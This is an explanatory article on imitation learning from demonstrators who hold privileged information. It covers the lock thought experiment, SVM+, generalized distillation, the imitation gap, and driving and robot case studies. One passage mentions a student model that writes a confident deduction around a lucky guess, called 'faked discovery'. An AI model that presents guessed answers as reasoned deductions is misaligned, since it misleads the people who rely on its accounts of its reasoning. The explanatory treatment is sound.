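# Learning from demonstrators who already knew the answer

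## What it means for a demonstrator to know the answer in advance

Machine-learning systems often learn by copying. A person or another model, called the demonstrator, performs a task while a computer records the steps. A second model, called the student, is then trained to be more likely to produce the same steps in the same circumstances. This method assumes, though people rarely say so, that the student will later have whatever information the demonstrator relied on. Often the student won't have it, because the demonstrator may have read the solution beforehand, seen how things turned out, or had a better view. Information that is present during training but missing when the student performs the task is called privileged information. It can lead the demonstrator to take correct steps that the student has no grounds to take.

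An episode on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a website where people post and answer mathematical questions, gives an idea of how this looks from outside. On 11 November 2013 a user asked for the value of

$$\int_{-1}^{1}\frac{1}{x}\sqrt{\frac{1+x}{1-x}}\;\ln\frac{2x^2+2x+1}{2x^2-2x+1}\,dx$$

and wanted a closed form, meaning an exact expression instead of a string of decimals. The computer programs the user had tried gave none, and within five minutes somebody asked in a comment whether there was any reason to think one existed. Four and a half hours after the question, a user named Cleo posted $4\pi\,\mathrm{arccot}\sqrt{\varphi}$, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio, with no derivation at all. Parshall, in *Cleo, the Mysterious Math Menace*, a Scientific American podcast episode, tells what followed. Ron Gordon, a patent agent and former physicist, spent most of a weekend and about half a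 legal pad deriving the result, and Cleo turned out to be right.

People guessed at a famous mathematician, or at unreleased software. In 2025 Vladimir Reshetnikov, a software developer, confirmed that the account was his. So was the account that had asked the question. The four and a half hours that impressed everyone therefore tell us nothing about how fast anybody can solve such an integral, since one person chose both moments. (This doesn't prove that Reshetnikov had the closed form before he asked. It does mean that readers had no way to tell.)

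Gordon is the more useful example of the two because he had clearly seen the answer before he wrote up his derivation. Partway through, he had a polynomial of degree eight in a denominator, which, he told Parshall, would normally mean that the integral can't be done. He then noticed a symmetry, reduced the problem to a quadratic, and got the golden ratio. Perhaps he would have continued anyway, but seeing the golden ratio in the answer gives a person a reason to continue that the integral alone does not, and Gordon does say that Cleo's post strengthened his determination to finish. A reader can check that every line of the derivation is valid. But a model that learns to copy it also learns to continue at degree eight, and nothing in the mathematics up to that line explains why continuing was likely to work.

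### A lock with ten codes

Suppose each lock's code is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, and nothing on the outside of the lock reveals it. Somebody tells the demonstrator the code, the demonstrator enters it, and the camera records one successful try. After a thousand locks, the recordings contain a thousand successes, roughly a hundred for each code, and no failures. They therefore don't show what to do after a failed try or how to work through the codes.

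Now the student faces a new lock without knowing its code. From the recordings, it can learn at most that each code is the first entry about a tenth of the time. Its first entry therefore fails nine times in ten, and no recording shows what to do after a wrong code.

Students that learn by copying also often reach states the expert never met, simply because demonstrating every possible situation would be impractical, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) note in their survey, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. The usual remedy is to collect more demonstrations. This doesn't help in the lock example, where an informed demonstrator never fails and even a million recordings would contain no failed tries.

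A demonstrator who doesn't know the code and tries 0, then 1, then 2, and so on needs 5.5 tries on average, so its demonstrations look worse than the informed demonstrator's. But the student can reproduce every step, since 4 always follows a failed 3, and a student that copies the procedure opens every lock within ten tries. The informed demonstrator's student succeeds on the first try one time in ten. If that try fails, what it does next depends on the rest of its training. "Imitation gap" is the literature's term for the loss that arises because the demonstrator acted on information the student lacks.

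### How a student learns from recordings

Osa and colleagues describe learning from demonstrations as finding a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) whose distribution of behaviour matches the expert's as closely as possible. The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which trains the student to give high probability to each step the demonstrator took. An early success was ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon project in which a neural network with one hidden layer of five units learned to turn small camera images into driving actions.

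Learning from a demonstrator is useful partly because people can often show a task that they could not program. The more important reason for this subject is that it reduces trial and error. Osa and colleagues explain that an expert spares the learner a great deal of exploration, and they point to theoretical work in which imitation may need exponentially fewer samples than trial and error. Leaving out the search is therefore usually the whole benefit of having a demonstrator, and it is a defect only where the student will have to do the searching itself.

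Language models learn by a version of the same method. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Training measures the error with the log-loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when $p$ is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, 2.30 when it is one tenth, and 4.61 when it is one hundredth. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss over a vast amount of text. If the text is somebody's recorded work, next-token prediction is behaviour cloning with tokens as the steps.

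Suppose the thousand lock recordings are sentences, each giving the code that the demonstrator entered. A student without the code cannot get its average loss on a digit of the code below $\ln 10$, about 2.30, on new locks, however long it trains. The demonstrator would have a loss of zero on the same digit. The loss formula doesn't depend on how the demonstrator learned the digit, so a 7 gives the same training signal whether the demonstrator deduced it or read it off a slip of paper.

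One more quantity comes up constantly in this literature. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average extra log-loss you pay for predicting with one set of probabilities when events follow another. Say it rains on nine days in ten and a forecaster always gives even odds. That forecaster's average loss is 0.693, the best possible is 0.325, and the KL divergence is the difference, 0.368. In symbols, with $q$ for the true probabilities and $p$ for the forecast,

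$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

If the two are swapped, so that the real odds are even and the forecast is nine in ten, the KL divergence is 0.511, so the order matters. It also matters when training a student, because minimising log-loss on recordings amounts to minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is the demonstrator and $p$ is the student. Osa and colleagues point out that when the student is too simple to reproduce everything the demonstrators did, minimising the divergence in this direction makes it average over their different behaviours, while the reverse direction makes it settle on one. If half the drivers in the data pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, averaging is worse than settling on one side.

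Four further terms describe how developers turn a next-token predictor into something that solves problems.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Since each new token depends on the text so far, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions paired with good responses. If those responses include chains of thought, the model also learns to copy the reasoning token by token, so it matters a good deal whether the writer could see the answer.

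In reinforcement learning from checked answers, the student instead writes its own attempts. A checker compares each final answer with the known one (or runs a test, or verifies a proof), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Somebody still knows the answer in advance, but the student receives that knowledge only as a grade on work it did with its own information. In the lock example, a student with ten tries earns more reward by moving on to an untested code after a failure, so training can strengthen that habit if the student already does it sometimes. If the rules allow only one try, no code earns more than any other, so there is nothing to learn. Developers commonly use imitation first and then trial and error. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, began by imitating human games.

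Distillation trains a student model on the output of another model, the teacher. The student may copy the teacher's text or match its probabilities at every token, with the mismatch often measured by KL divergence. A teacher without the code gives each digit a probability of one tenth, and the student learns the same uncertainty. A teacher that has the code gives 7 a probability of one, and its divergence from a student that gives each digit one tenth is again 2.30. Training will push the student towards 7 on this lock, which won't help it with the next one.

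### Four ways to be ahead of the student

"Knowing the answer" covers several situations that call for different remedies, so it's worth separating them.

A demonstrator can see facts about the world that are hidden from the student. In a driving simulator, a program that reads the position of every car and pedestrian from the simulator's records can brake for a pedestrian behind a parked van. The student gets only the camera image, which shows the van but not the pedestrian. Osa and colleagues count differences between what the expert and the learner can observe as an ordinary difficulty in robotics. In the lock example, such a demonstrator would have an X-ray of the mechanism.

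A demonstrator can also know the answer because somebody supplied it. For example, a developer gives a model a mathematics problem and its solution, asks for the reasoning that leads there, and trains another model on the resulting text. This text is an answer-shown trace; an answer-blind trace is one whose writer had only the problem.

A demonstrator can also learn the answer afterwards. For example, a radiologist who has seen the biopsy result might go back to an old scan and mark a faint shadow as an obvious tumour. This is a hindsight label, and a student trained on it will treat faint shadows as stronger evidence of a tumour than they were to anyone reading the scan at the time. In the lock example, a reviewer who has seen the lock open on 7 might label an earlier try of 3 a mistake, although 3 was as good a choice as any when it was made.

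The last advantage is a long search that the student doesn't see. A mathematician may spend months on failed approaches and then publish a clean four-page proof. Similarly, a demonstrator may try codes until one opens the lock, reset it, and only then start recording. The student could have done the same search given the same time, because the demonstrator used no information that the student couldn't get. Recording the search too is an easy remedy, at least in principle. It doesn't help when the demonstrator used an X-ray of the lock, because the student would still need the X-ray or a different way of opening locks.

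The slip of paper, the X-ray and the offstage search all produce the same film, in which somebody enters 7 and the lock opens. A viewer can't tell from the film alone which of these advantages the demonstrator had.

### What the problem is often mistaken for

This problem differs from wrong labels. If the demonstrator entered 4 and a clerk wrote down 7, the record would be false, and checking it against the lock would expose the error. In the recordings discussed here, every entry is accurate and every lock opens, so a correctness filter, which keeps only traces whose final answer is right, would keep all of them. Filtering would even favor the informed demonstrator, who always succeeds.

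A demonstrator may also be merely more skilled. A locksmith who feels a slight resistance in the dial at the right digit is using a signal that the student could feel too, given the same fingers and enough practice. The useful test is whether a perfect reasoner with only the student's information could justify the step. If it could, the shortfall is one of skill, and more data or a larger model may close it. If it couldn't, they won't. (Offstage search sits awkwardly on this line, since a perfect reasoner could justify the final step but only after doing the work that the record leaves out.)

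Test answers that leak into training data cause nearly the opposite problem. A student that has memorised that lock number 12 opens on 7 will score well on that lock, so the score overstates what it can do with a new one. A student that learned from an informed demonstrator doesn't have the answer to a new lock but tends to act as if it did. Both problems can occur in the same training run, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

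It remains unclear what the student learns from steps it could not have justified, and how anyone would notice. The arithmetic of the lock tells us only that the first guess has a one in ten chance of being right. After that, the student may use a search procedure it picked up from other data, repeat the code that just failed, or write a confident deduction around a lucky guess, which is a case of faked discovery. All three students look the same on locks where the first guess is right, so anyone who wants to tell them apart has to look at the other nine in ten.

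## Privileged information as a help to the learner

The term "privileged information" comes from researchers who saw it as a benefit. Vladimir Vapnik, who co-invented the support vector machine, thought human students need far fewer examples than learning machines do because humans have teachers who explain things. Vapnik and Vashist (2009) formalized this idea in *A new learning paradigm*. An ordinary training set has pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ describes an example and $y$ is its correct label. In learning using privileged information, a teacher adds a third item, $x^*$, so the student trains on triples $(x, x^*, y)$. The goal is still a rule that predicts $y$ from $x$ alone with as few errors as possible.

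*SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides on the 2009 paper, lists that paper's examples. A doctor wants to predict a treatment's outcome after a year from a patient's current symptoms, and the records of earlier patients also include their symptoms at three, six and nine months. A program has to recognise cancer in the pixels of a biopsy image, and each training image also comes with a pathologist's report. A trader predicting an exchange rate has historical data that continue past the moment of prediction. The oddest example is telling handwritten 5s from 8s in 10×10-pixel images. Here $x^*$ consists of 21 scores for qualities such as aggressiveness (0 to 2) and tilting to the right (0 to 3), translated from an independent expert's "poetic" descriptions of the digits.

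These examples differ in whether $x$ already contains the privileged information. The pathologist writes the report from the image, so a good enough reader of pixels could get everything in it from $x$. The nine-month symptoms include facts that nobody could have observed in the patient on the first day. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, remark that no rule based on $x^*$ can beat the best possible rule based on $x$, "since all information originates in space X". That is true of the biopsies but not of another example in the same paper, where $x$ is what doctors know before an operation and $x^*$ includes complications during it.

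### From the support vector machine to SVM+

A support vector machine separates two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, by a flat boundary. It computes $w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ contains one number per feature and $b$ is an offset, and predicts the class from the sign. If the two classes separate cleanly, training picks the boundary with the widest empty band, or margin, around it. Usually they don't, so each training example $i$ gets a slack $\xi_i$, the amount by which it may fall short of its side of the margin:

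$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, a small $\|w\|$ means a wide margin, and $C$ sets the price of slack relative to width.

Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that the slacks are what makes learning slow, because each of them is a separate unknown. With 20 features and 1,000 patients, training has to estimate 21 numbers for the boundary and another 1,000 for the slacks. Their method, SVM+, makes the slack a function of the privileged information, $\xi_i=w^*\cdot x^*_i+b^*$. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, write the problem as

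$$\min_{w,b,w^*,b^*}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w^*\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^*\cdot x^*_i+b^*)$$

subject to $y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-(w^*\cdot x^*_i+b^*)$ and $w^*\cdot x^*_i+b^*\ge 0$ for every $i$. The new symbols are $w^*$, with one number per privileged feature, the offset $b^*$, and $\gamma$, which penalises a large $w^*$ and so keeps the slack function simple. With five privileged features, the 1,021 unknowns become 27. After training, one throws $w^*$ and $b^*$ away and keeps the boundary.

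In the surgery example, suppose a patient who looked healthy beforehand did badly because of a complication. An ordinary support vector machine has only $x$ and $y$, and may shift its boundary to fit this patient. SVM+ also has the teacher's record of the operation, which in effect marks the hard examples, so it can give slack to patients with complications as a group. It can't as easily give slack to one outlier whose operation went smoothly, because slack is a function of the record, and everybody else with a similar record would get it too.

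### The claimed gain in speed

The bound on the gap between the student's error and the best achievable error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of training examples $n$ when no rule in the student's class fits the data perfectly, and like $1/n$ when some rule does. In Vapnik and Izmailov's example, a guarantee that takes 100,000 examples at the slower rate takes 320, roughly the square root, at the faster one.

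The fast rate also holds on hard problems if an oracle supplies the slacks that belong to the best possible rule. No real teacher knows these slacks, so Pechyony and Vapnik worked out what a real teacher would have to provide instead. They analysed Privileged ERM, a simplified relative of SVM+. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data. The main condition is that some available function of $x^*$ matches the loss of the best rule in the student's class on each example. If no function does, their bound still shrinks like $1/n$, but towards a level of error that may be worse. The combined problem of finding the rule and the slack function must also be quick to learn.

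Pechyony and Vapnik give an example with four points on a line. The student's best rule has an error of $\tfrac14-2\varepsilon$ and a rival has $\tfrac14+\varepsilon$, so telling them apart takes many examples when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Ordinary learning can stay at the slow rate until the number of examples $n$ reaches about $1/(18\varepsilon^2)$, or roughly 55,000 for $\varepsilon=0.001$. The teacher then chooses $x^*$ so that any slack function that would allow the rival has an error of at least one half, and the fast rate applies from the twelfth example. This proves that a teacher can help enormously, but this teacher is designed around the one wrong rule that causes the trouble. The paper leaves bounds for SVM+ itself to future work.

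One lemma in their proof is also false. It concerns the VC dimension, a measure of a class's flexibility: the largest number of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way. The lemma claims that the dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the student's dimension $d$ and the slack functions' dimension $d^*$. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found two classes of dimension 1 that combine to give 3, and proved an upper bound of about $13.8\,(d+d^*+1)$ for the case where each loss is 0 or 1. A constant factor like this doesn't by itself destroy a $1/n$ rate. Their other result matters more in practice: Privileged ERM can have a better worst-case guarantee than ordinary learning only if $d^*$ is at most about $2.25\,d$. Rich privileged information, such as high-resolution scans for a student that gets blurry ones, can easily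 break that limit. (They note that $x^*$ might still make the computation easier, which their analysis leaves out.)

### Knowledge transfer and generalized distillation

SVM+ uses the pathologist's report only to judge how hard an image is, which seems to waste much of the report's content. Vapnik and Izmailov's second mechanism, knowledge transfer, uses more of it. This method first trains a classifier on the reports, then breaks the classifier into a small number of pieces, each measuring how similar a report is to a prototype $u^*_k$. One piece might measure closeness to a typical description of aggressive cell growth. For each piece, the method then fits a function $\phi_k(x)$ that predicts the piece's value from the image. The student builds its final rule from these predictions.

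The best such prediction, measured by squared error, is the piece's average value over all cases with the same $x$. So the student gets an estimate of what the pathologist would probably have written, which is useful if that is easier to estimate than whether the patient has cancer. With the ten-code lock, the same procedure would predict 4.5 every time.

Vapnik and Izmailov tried the method on aerial video, where the task was to detect whether a picture contained a target. The student had 15 features from a wide-angle, low-resolution camera, and $x^*$ was 116 features from a narrow-angle, high-resolution one. With 192 training examples, the largest number they tried, knowledge transfer closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between a classifier using the low-resolution features and one using the high-resolution features. The high-resolution classifier still made only half as many errors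 as the student.

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, with Vapnik among them, proposed a simpler recipe that works for neural networks too. Generalized distillation has three steps:

1. Train a teacher model $f_t$ to predict $y$ from $x^*$.
2. Compute its soft labels $s_i=\sigma(f_t(x^*_i)/T)$, where $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities and a higher temperature $T$ makes these more even.
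3. Train the student $f_s$ on $x$ to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)\Big].$$

The loss $\ell$ is the log-loss, averaged over the soft label's probabilities in the second term. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student imitates the teacher rather than the true labels. A soft label of 0.6 marks a case as borderline, which the plain label "cancer" does not. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that students therefore generally learn faster from soft labels.

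Their toy experiments are more informative than the theory. Each used 200 training examples with 50 features, and accuracy is the percentage correct on 10,000 new examples.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Student without $x^*$ | Student with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary (the labels are noisy) | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| Clean features, of which the student gets a noisy copy | 90 | 68 | 70 |
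| The three features that matter, the same for all examples | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

All four teachers are highly accurate, but only two help the student. In the third row, the student has all 50 features and needs to learn only which ones to use, and that knowledge applies to every new example. In the fourth row, the three relevant features change with each example, and the student has no way to tell which they are. The second row's teacher knows what each example looked like before the noise was added, which doesn't help the student with the next example. Lopez-Paz and colleagues call the two-point gain there statistically insignificant. A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness because the student can learn facts about the task but mostly can't learn facts about a single example.

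### Weights can reproduce SVM+

A weighted support vector machine replaces the single penalty $C$ with a separate weight $c_i$ for each example. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, proved that for every SVM+ solution there are weights with which this older method finds the same solution. These weights are $c_i=\alpha_i+\beta_i$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the multipliers that the SVM+ optimisation attaches to example $i$'s two constraints. The pathologist's notes therefore affect the finished classifier only through the weight each image receives.

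The converse is false, because SVM+ cannot reach some of the weighted machine's solutions. For example, if points at 1, 2 and 3 on a line have labels $+$, $-$ and $+$ and weights 4, 6 and 2, the weighted machine draws its boundary at 1.5 and gets the third point wrong. No choice of $x^*$ leads SVM+ to this solution, because in any SVM+ solution the average slack under the implied weights is at least the plain average. Here the weighted average is 2/3 and the plain average is 4/3. SVM+ can therefore only shift emphasis towards the examples with the most slack, which hurts when those examples are mislabelled.

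This doesn't make privileged information redundant, because good weights still have to be found, and the theorem gets them from an SVM+ solution that required $x^*$. Lapin and colleagues say that neither method is "better", and that SVM+ is a reasonable choice for anyone who has privileged features.

### Whether the gains are real

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) ran the harshest test so far in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*. They reran the first toy experiment in the table with more data. Distillation raised the student's accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 examples and from 92% to 95% with 500, but with 2,000 the student reached 95% with or without it. They also repeated an experiment with handwritten digits in which the teacher gets images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student gets 7 by 7. The original experiment stopped training after 50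 passes through the data, and the advantage disappeared when all the models trained for longer.

Provodin and colleagues then examined the method in *Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022), which uses the identity of the person who labelled each example as $x^*$ to reduce the harm from careless labellers' mistakes. The network has two output branches on a shared base, and only one branch receives $x^*$. When they fed that branch zeros instead, they got the same benefit on a synthetic task, so the benefit there came from the network's design. Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014) had raised a similar doubt about SVM+ in *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+*. According to Provodin and colleagues, SVM+ gave the same results as an ordinary support vector machine in experiments that used random numbers as $x^*$.

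Finally, they tried both neural methods on four real datasets and found no gain on any of them. One task was to predict whether an online shopper would buy, with clicks and additions to the shopping cart as $x^*$. A teacher that kept this information scored 73.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The ordinary student scored 63.1, and the two students trained with privileged information both scored 62.9.

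Lopez-Paz and colleagues had said that a teacher helps most when examples are scarce, so the result with more data counts less against them. The longer training runs and the zeros are harder to answer. One of the original examples, the patient's later symptoms, has better evidence. In *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021) used measurements made between the prediction and the outcome as $x^*$. They proved that these measurements make learning more efficient when each depends linearly on the one before, with Gaussian noise. On three real datasets their method generally beat ordinary learning, especially with little data. This makes sense because intermediate measurements break one long prediction into several short ones.

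Privileged information can hurt a learner when it predicts the label too well. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) found that methods using such information often did worse than methods that ignored it. Privileged information helped most when it let a network easily tell correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones.

### Shaping the learning or deciding the target

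In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) distinguish how much $x^*$ could help a predictor that kept it from how much of that help remains when the predictor no longer has it. They write that privileged information "changes how *h* is learned, but not what information *h* may use", where $h$ is the finished predictor. In the classical setting the target also stays fixed, which people seldom mention because it seems obvious. For example, notes on an operation can affect which patients count for more in training, or which features the student relies on, but they don't change the label, which is whether the patient recovered.

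The lock recordings use privileged information differently. The student's target is the digit the demonstrator entered, and the demonstrator entered 7 because 7 was written on a slip of paper. The two uses differ in whether removing $x^*$ would change the target when the student's input and the true outcome stay fixed. The surgery label would stay the same, but an honest demonstrator without the slip might have started with 0.

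Generalized distillation falls between the two, at a point set by $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ the target is the true label, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the teacher's prediction from $x^*$. Using the teacher's prediction as the target can be harmless for a single prediction. In the lock example, the student still learns to assign each digit a probability of one tenth, which is correct given its information.

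The classical guarantees apply to learners such as classifiers, which make one prediction per example and whose predictions don't affect what they see next. A student that acts has to deal with the results of its actions. The guarantees therefore offer little reassurance about a robot that copies a teacher with access to the simulator's records, or about privileged self-distillation, which trains a language model on token-by-token targets from a copy of itself that sees the solution.

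## The imitation gap: copying an expert who sees more

When a student learns to act, privileged information can harm it in a way that it can't harm a classifier, because the student's targets are the demonstrator's own actions. The demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_E(a|h,s)$, where $h$ is everything the student has observed and done so far and $s$ is a fact that only the demonstrator knows. The student has to choose using $h$ alone, with probability $\pi(a|h)$. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between these two policies the imitation gap. Other papers measure the gap as the demonstrator's average reward minus the student's, which is more useful because a student can act differently without doing worse.

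### What the best possible clone does

Behaviour cloning minimises the average log-loss on the demonstrator's actions. Take all the moments in the training data that share the same $h$. In a fraction $p(s|h)$ of them the hidden fact is $s$, so the student's average loss at $h$ is

$$-\sum_s p(s|h)\sum_a \pi_E(a|h,s)\,\ln \pi(a|h).$$

The student's probability $\pi(a|h)$ is the same for every $s$, so we can sum over $s$ first. Call the result $\bar\pi(a|h)=\sum_s p(s|h)\,\pi_E(a|h,s)$. The loss then splits into two parts:

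$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a|h)\ln\pi(a|h)\;=\;-\sum_a\bar\pi(a|h)\ln\bar\pi(a|h)\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi).$$

Only the KL divergence depends on the student, and it is zero only when $\pi=\bar\pi$. The best clone is therefore

$$\pi(a|h)=\sum_s p(s|h)\,\pi_E(a|h,s),$$

which is the demonstrator's policy averaged over what the student can't see. Weihs and colleagues prove the same result, on the assumption that the student's network can represent any policy based on $h$. More recordings or a bigger network bring the student closer to this average, but the average itself stays where it is. (The derivation works equally well when the actions are a language model's tokens.)

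The formula also shows why clones don't learn to gather information. Suppose an action lowers the reward, and its only benefit is to reveal $s$. An optimal demonstrator already knows $s$, so it never takes that action, whatever $s$ is. Every term in the sum is then zero, so the clone's probability of taking the action is also zero.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of a classic puzzle. One of two doors hides gold (a reward of 10) and the other hides a tiger (−100). The agent can listen before opening either door, which reduces its reward by 1. The demonstrator knows where the tiger is and goes straight to the gold. The clone sees only that the demonstrator opens each door half the time, so it does the same and averages −45. If listening is perfectly reliable, an agent that listens once and then opens the right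 door gets 9 (both figures ignore a small discount for delay). The paper's everyday example is a robot that learns to pick fruit from recordings of people, who judge ripeness partly by touch. The robot has only a camera, so it should turn a doubtful fruit around to see the other side, but nobody in the recordings does that.

The same difficulty arises in image models. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher gets the informative crop of a picture, and copying its answers can't teach the student to find that crop.

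### The lock and the lighthouse

For the first try at the ten-code lock, the formula gives each digit a probability of 1/10. If the student tries 3 and fails, the formula is undefined, because no recording contains that history and $p(s|h)$ is zero divided by zero. If the student keeps drawing at random from the same ten digits, it needs 10 tries on average, compared with 5.5 if it never repeats a digit.

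The standard fix for situations missing from the recordings is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student acts, the demonstrator gives the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached, and we add these answers to the training data. In the lock puzzle, after a failed 3, the informed demonstrator enters the right code, which must be one of the other nine, so the average becomes 1/9 for each of them. A student that remembers its failures then tries the remaining codes in random order, and it too needs 5.5 tries on average. The averaging is harmless here because a wrong guess uses up only one try and rules out a code. In the tiger puzzle, a wrong guess carries a penalty of 100, so DAgger wouldn't help.

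It wouldn't help in the lighthouse task of Weihs and colleagues either. The agent starts in the middle of a line that runs from $-N$ to $N$, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The agent can see only $i$ squares in each direction, while the demonstrator knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. Until an end comes into view, the clone steps left or right with probability one half each, because the demonstrator is equally likely to be heading either way.

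Take $N=10$ and $i=1$:

- The demonstrator needs 10 steps.
- A sensible searcher picks a side and walks 9 steps, at which point it can see the end. Half the time the goal is there, for a total of 10. Otherwise it walks 19 steps back the other way, for a total of 28. Its average is 19.
- The clone walks at random, and a random walk takes $9^2=81$ steps on average to get 9 squares from where it started. It then needs either 1 or 19 more, so its average is 91.

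The searcher averages $2N-i$ steps and the clone averages $(N-i)^2+N$. At $N=100$ and $i=1$, the searcher takes 199 steps on average and the clone takes 9,901. Weihs and colleagues describe both behaviours but don't give step counts for the line. The formulas follow from their rules.

The clone's problem isn't that it guesses. A searcher that tosses one coin and sticks to the result does fine. The clone tosses a new coin at every step, because nothing it has observed makes either end more likely. (This assumes, as Weihs and colleagues do, training histories in which past moves carry no information about the goal. In the demonstrator's own recordings a step right always follows a step right, so a student trained on those alone may take its own first toss as a clue, which is self-delusion.)

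Weihs and colleagues tested the effect on a two-dimensional version, with the goal in one of four corners of a square grid. They varied how far the student and its teacher could see, trained 25 students for each combination, and ran each student on 200 episodes. Students were near-optimal when their teachers saw exactly as far as they did, though at some settings only about half the runs came within 5% of the best possible performance. Students did much worse when their teachers saw even slightly farther, but the largest differences in sight didn't always do the most damage.

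### When there is no gap

The clone matches the demonstrator exactly if all the terms in the average are the same, meaning that $\pi_E(a|h,s)$ is the same for every $s$ possible given $h$. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, write this as $a^T\perp o^T\mid o^S$, which means that the teacher's action $a^T$ is statistically independent of the teacher's observation $o^T$ given the student's observation $o^S$. This can happen because the hidden fact doesn't affect the right action, or because the student can work the fact out. If the code were printed on the lock in tiny type, a student whose camera could read it would have no gap.

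Usually the student can infer the hidden state only approximately. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) measure the inaccuracy by a decodability error, which is one minus the probability of the most likely hidden state given the history $h$, averaged over histories. They prove that the demonstrator's total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds the averaged policy's by at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps. If the most likely state has probability 99.9% at each of 100 steps, the gap is at most 0.2. For the lock, the error is 0.9 on the first try alone, so the bound is at least 1.8, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

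Two well-known successes come close to meeting the condition. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a driver in two stages in the CARLA simulator. They first trained a privileged agent on about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. This agent got a bird's-eye map with the exact positions of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. They then trained a student, with one forward-facing camera, to copy the privileged agent. They reasoned that learning to drive from images requires learning both to see and to act, and that it's easier to learn these one at a time.

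In the main comparison, the final student completed 100% of the routes in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, but the privileged map was only part of the reason. Direct imitation of the autopilot completed 20% of these routes, and plain two-stage imitation 16%. Success rose to 64% when the privileged agent also labelled situations the student had reached through its own driving. It rose to 96% when the privileged agent instead supplied the action it would take under each possible command ("turn left", "go straight" and so on) at every recorded moment. Using both gave 100%. So the benefit came from having a teacher that could supply an action for any situation, which a fixed set of recordings can't do. The map made such a teacher easy to train.

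Lacking the map did the student no measurable harm in familiar weather. On a harder benchmark with traffic, run in a later version of the simulator, it completed 51% of routes in dense traffic and the privileged agent 46%, a difference within the noise. In new weather, the student completed only 70% of routes even on empty streets, while the privileged agent still completed 100%. The student had no trouble on the same streets in familiar weather, so the problem was poor perception. Moments when the camera lacks the crucial fact may be rare in these tests, but the formula still applies to them. If a pedestrian stands behind one parked van in a thousand, a clone trained with log-loss brakes at one van in a thousand, when it should slow down a little for all of them.

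*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) did something similar with a four-legged robot. In simulation, a network took 17 numbers that a real robot can't measure directly, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor, and compressed them into 8 for the walking policy. A second network then learned to estimate those 8 numbers from the last half second of the robot's own movements and commands. This works because a leg on ice doesn't move as commanded, so the difference between the command and the movement is evidence of ice.

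| Policy, in simulation | Episodes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Given the true hidden numbers | 76.2% |
| With the 8 numbers estimated from movement | 73.5% |
| Trained to cope with any conditions, no estimates | 62.4% |
| With the original 17 numbers estimated instead | 56.5% |

The last row fits the no-gap condition. The student needs to know only the aspects of the hidden facts that change the right action, and these can be much easier to estimate than the facts themselves. The robot also learns about the friction just by walking, whichever way it goes. In the lighthouse task, walking reveals the goal only if the agent keeps going in one direction, which the clone doesn't learn to do.

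Randomness makes hidden facts harder to recover. Song and colleagues compared copying an informed expert with learning from reward alone on three simulated walking tasks. Copying became less competitive as they added noise to the motors. They also found that copying an expert trained with extra motor noise can work better than copying one trained for the actual task.

### Switching between imitation and reward

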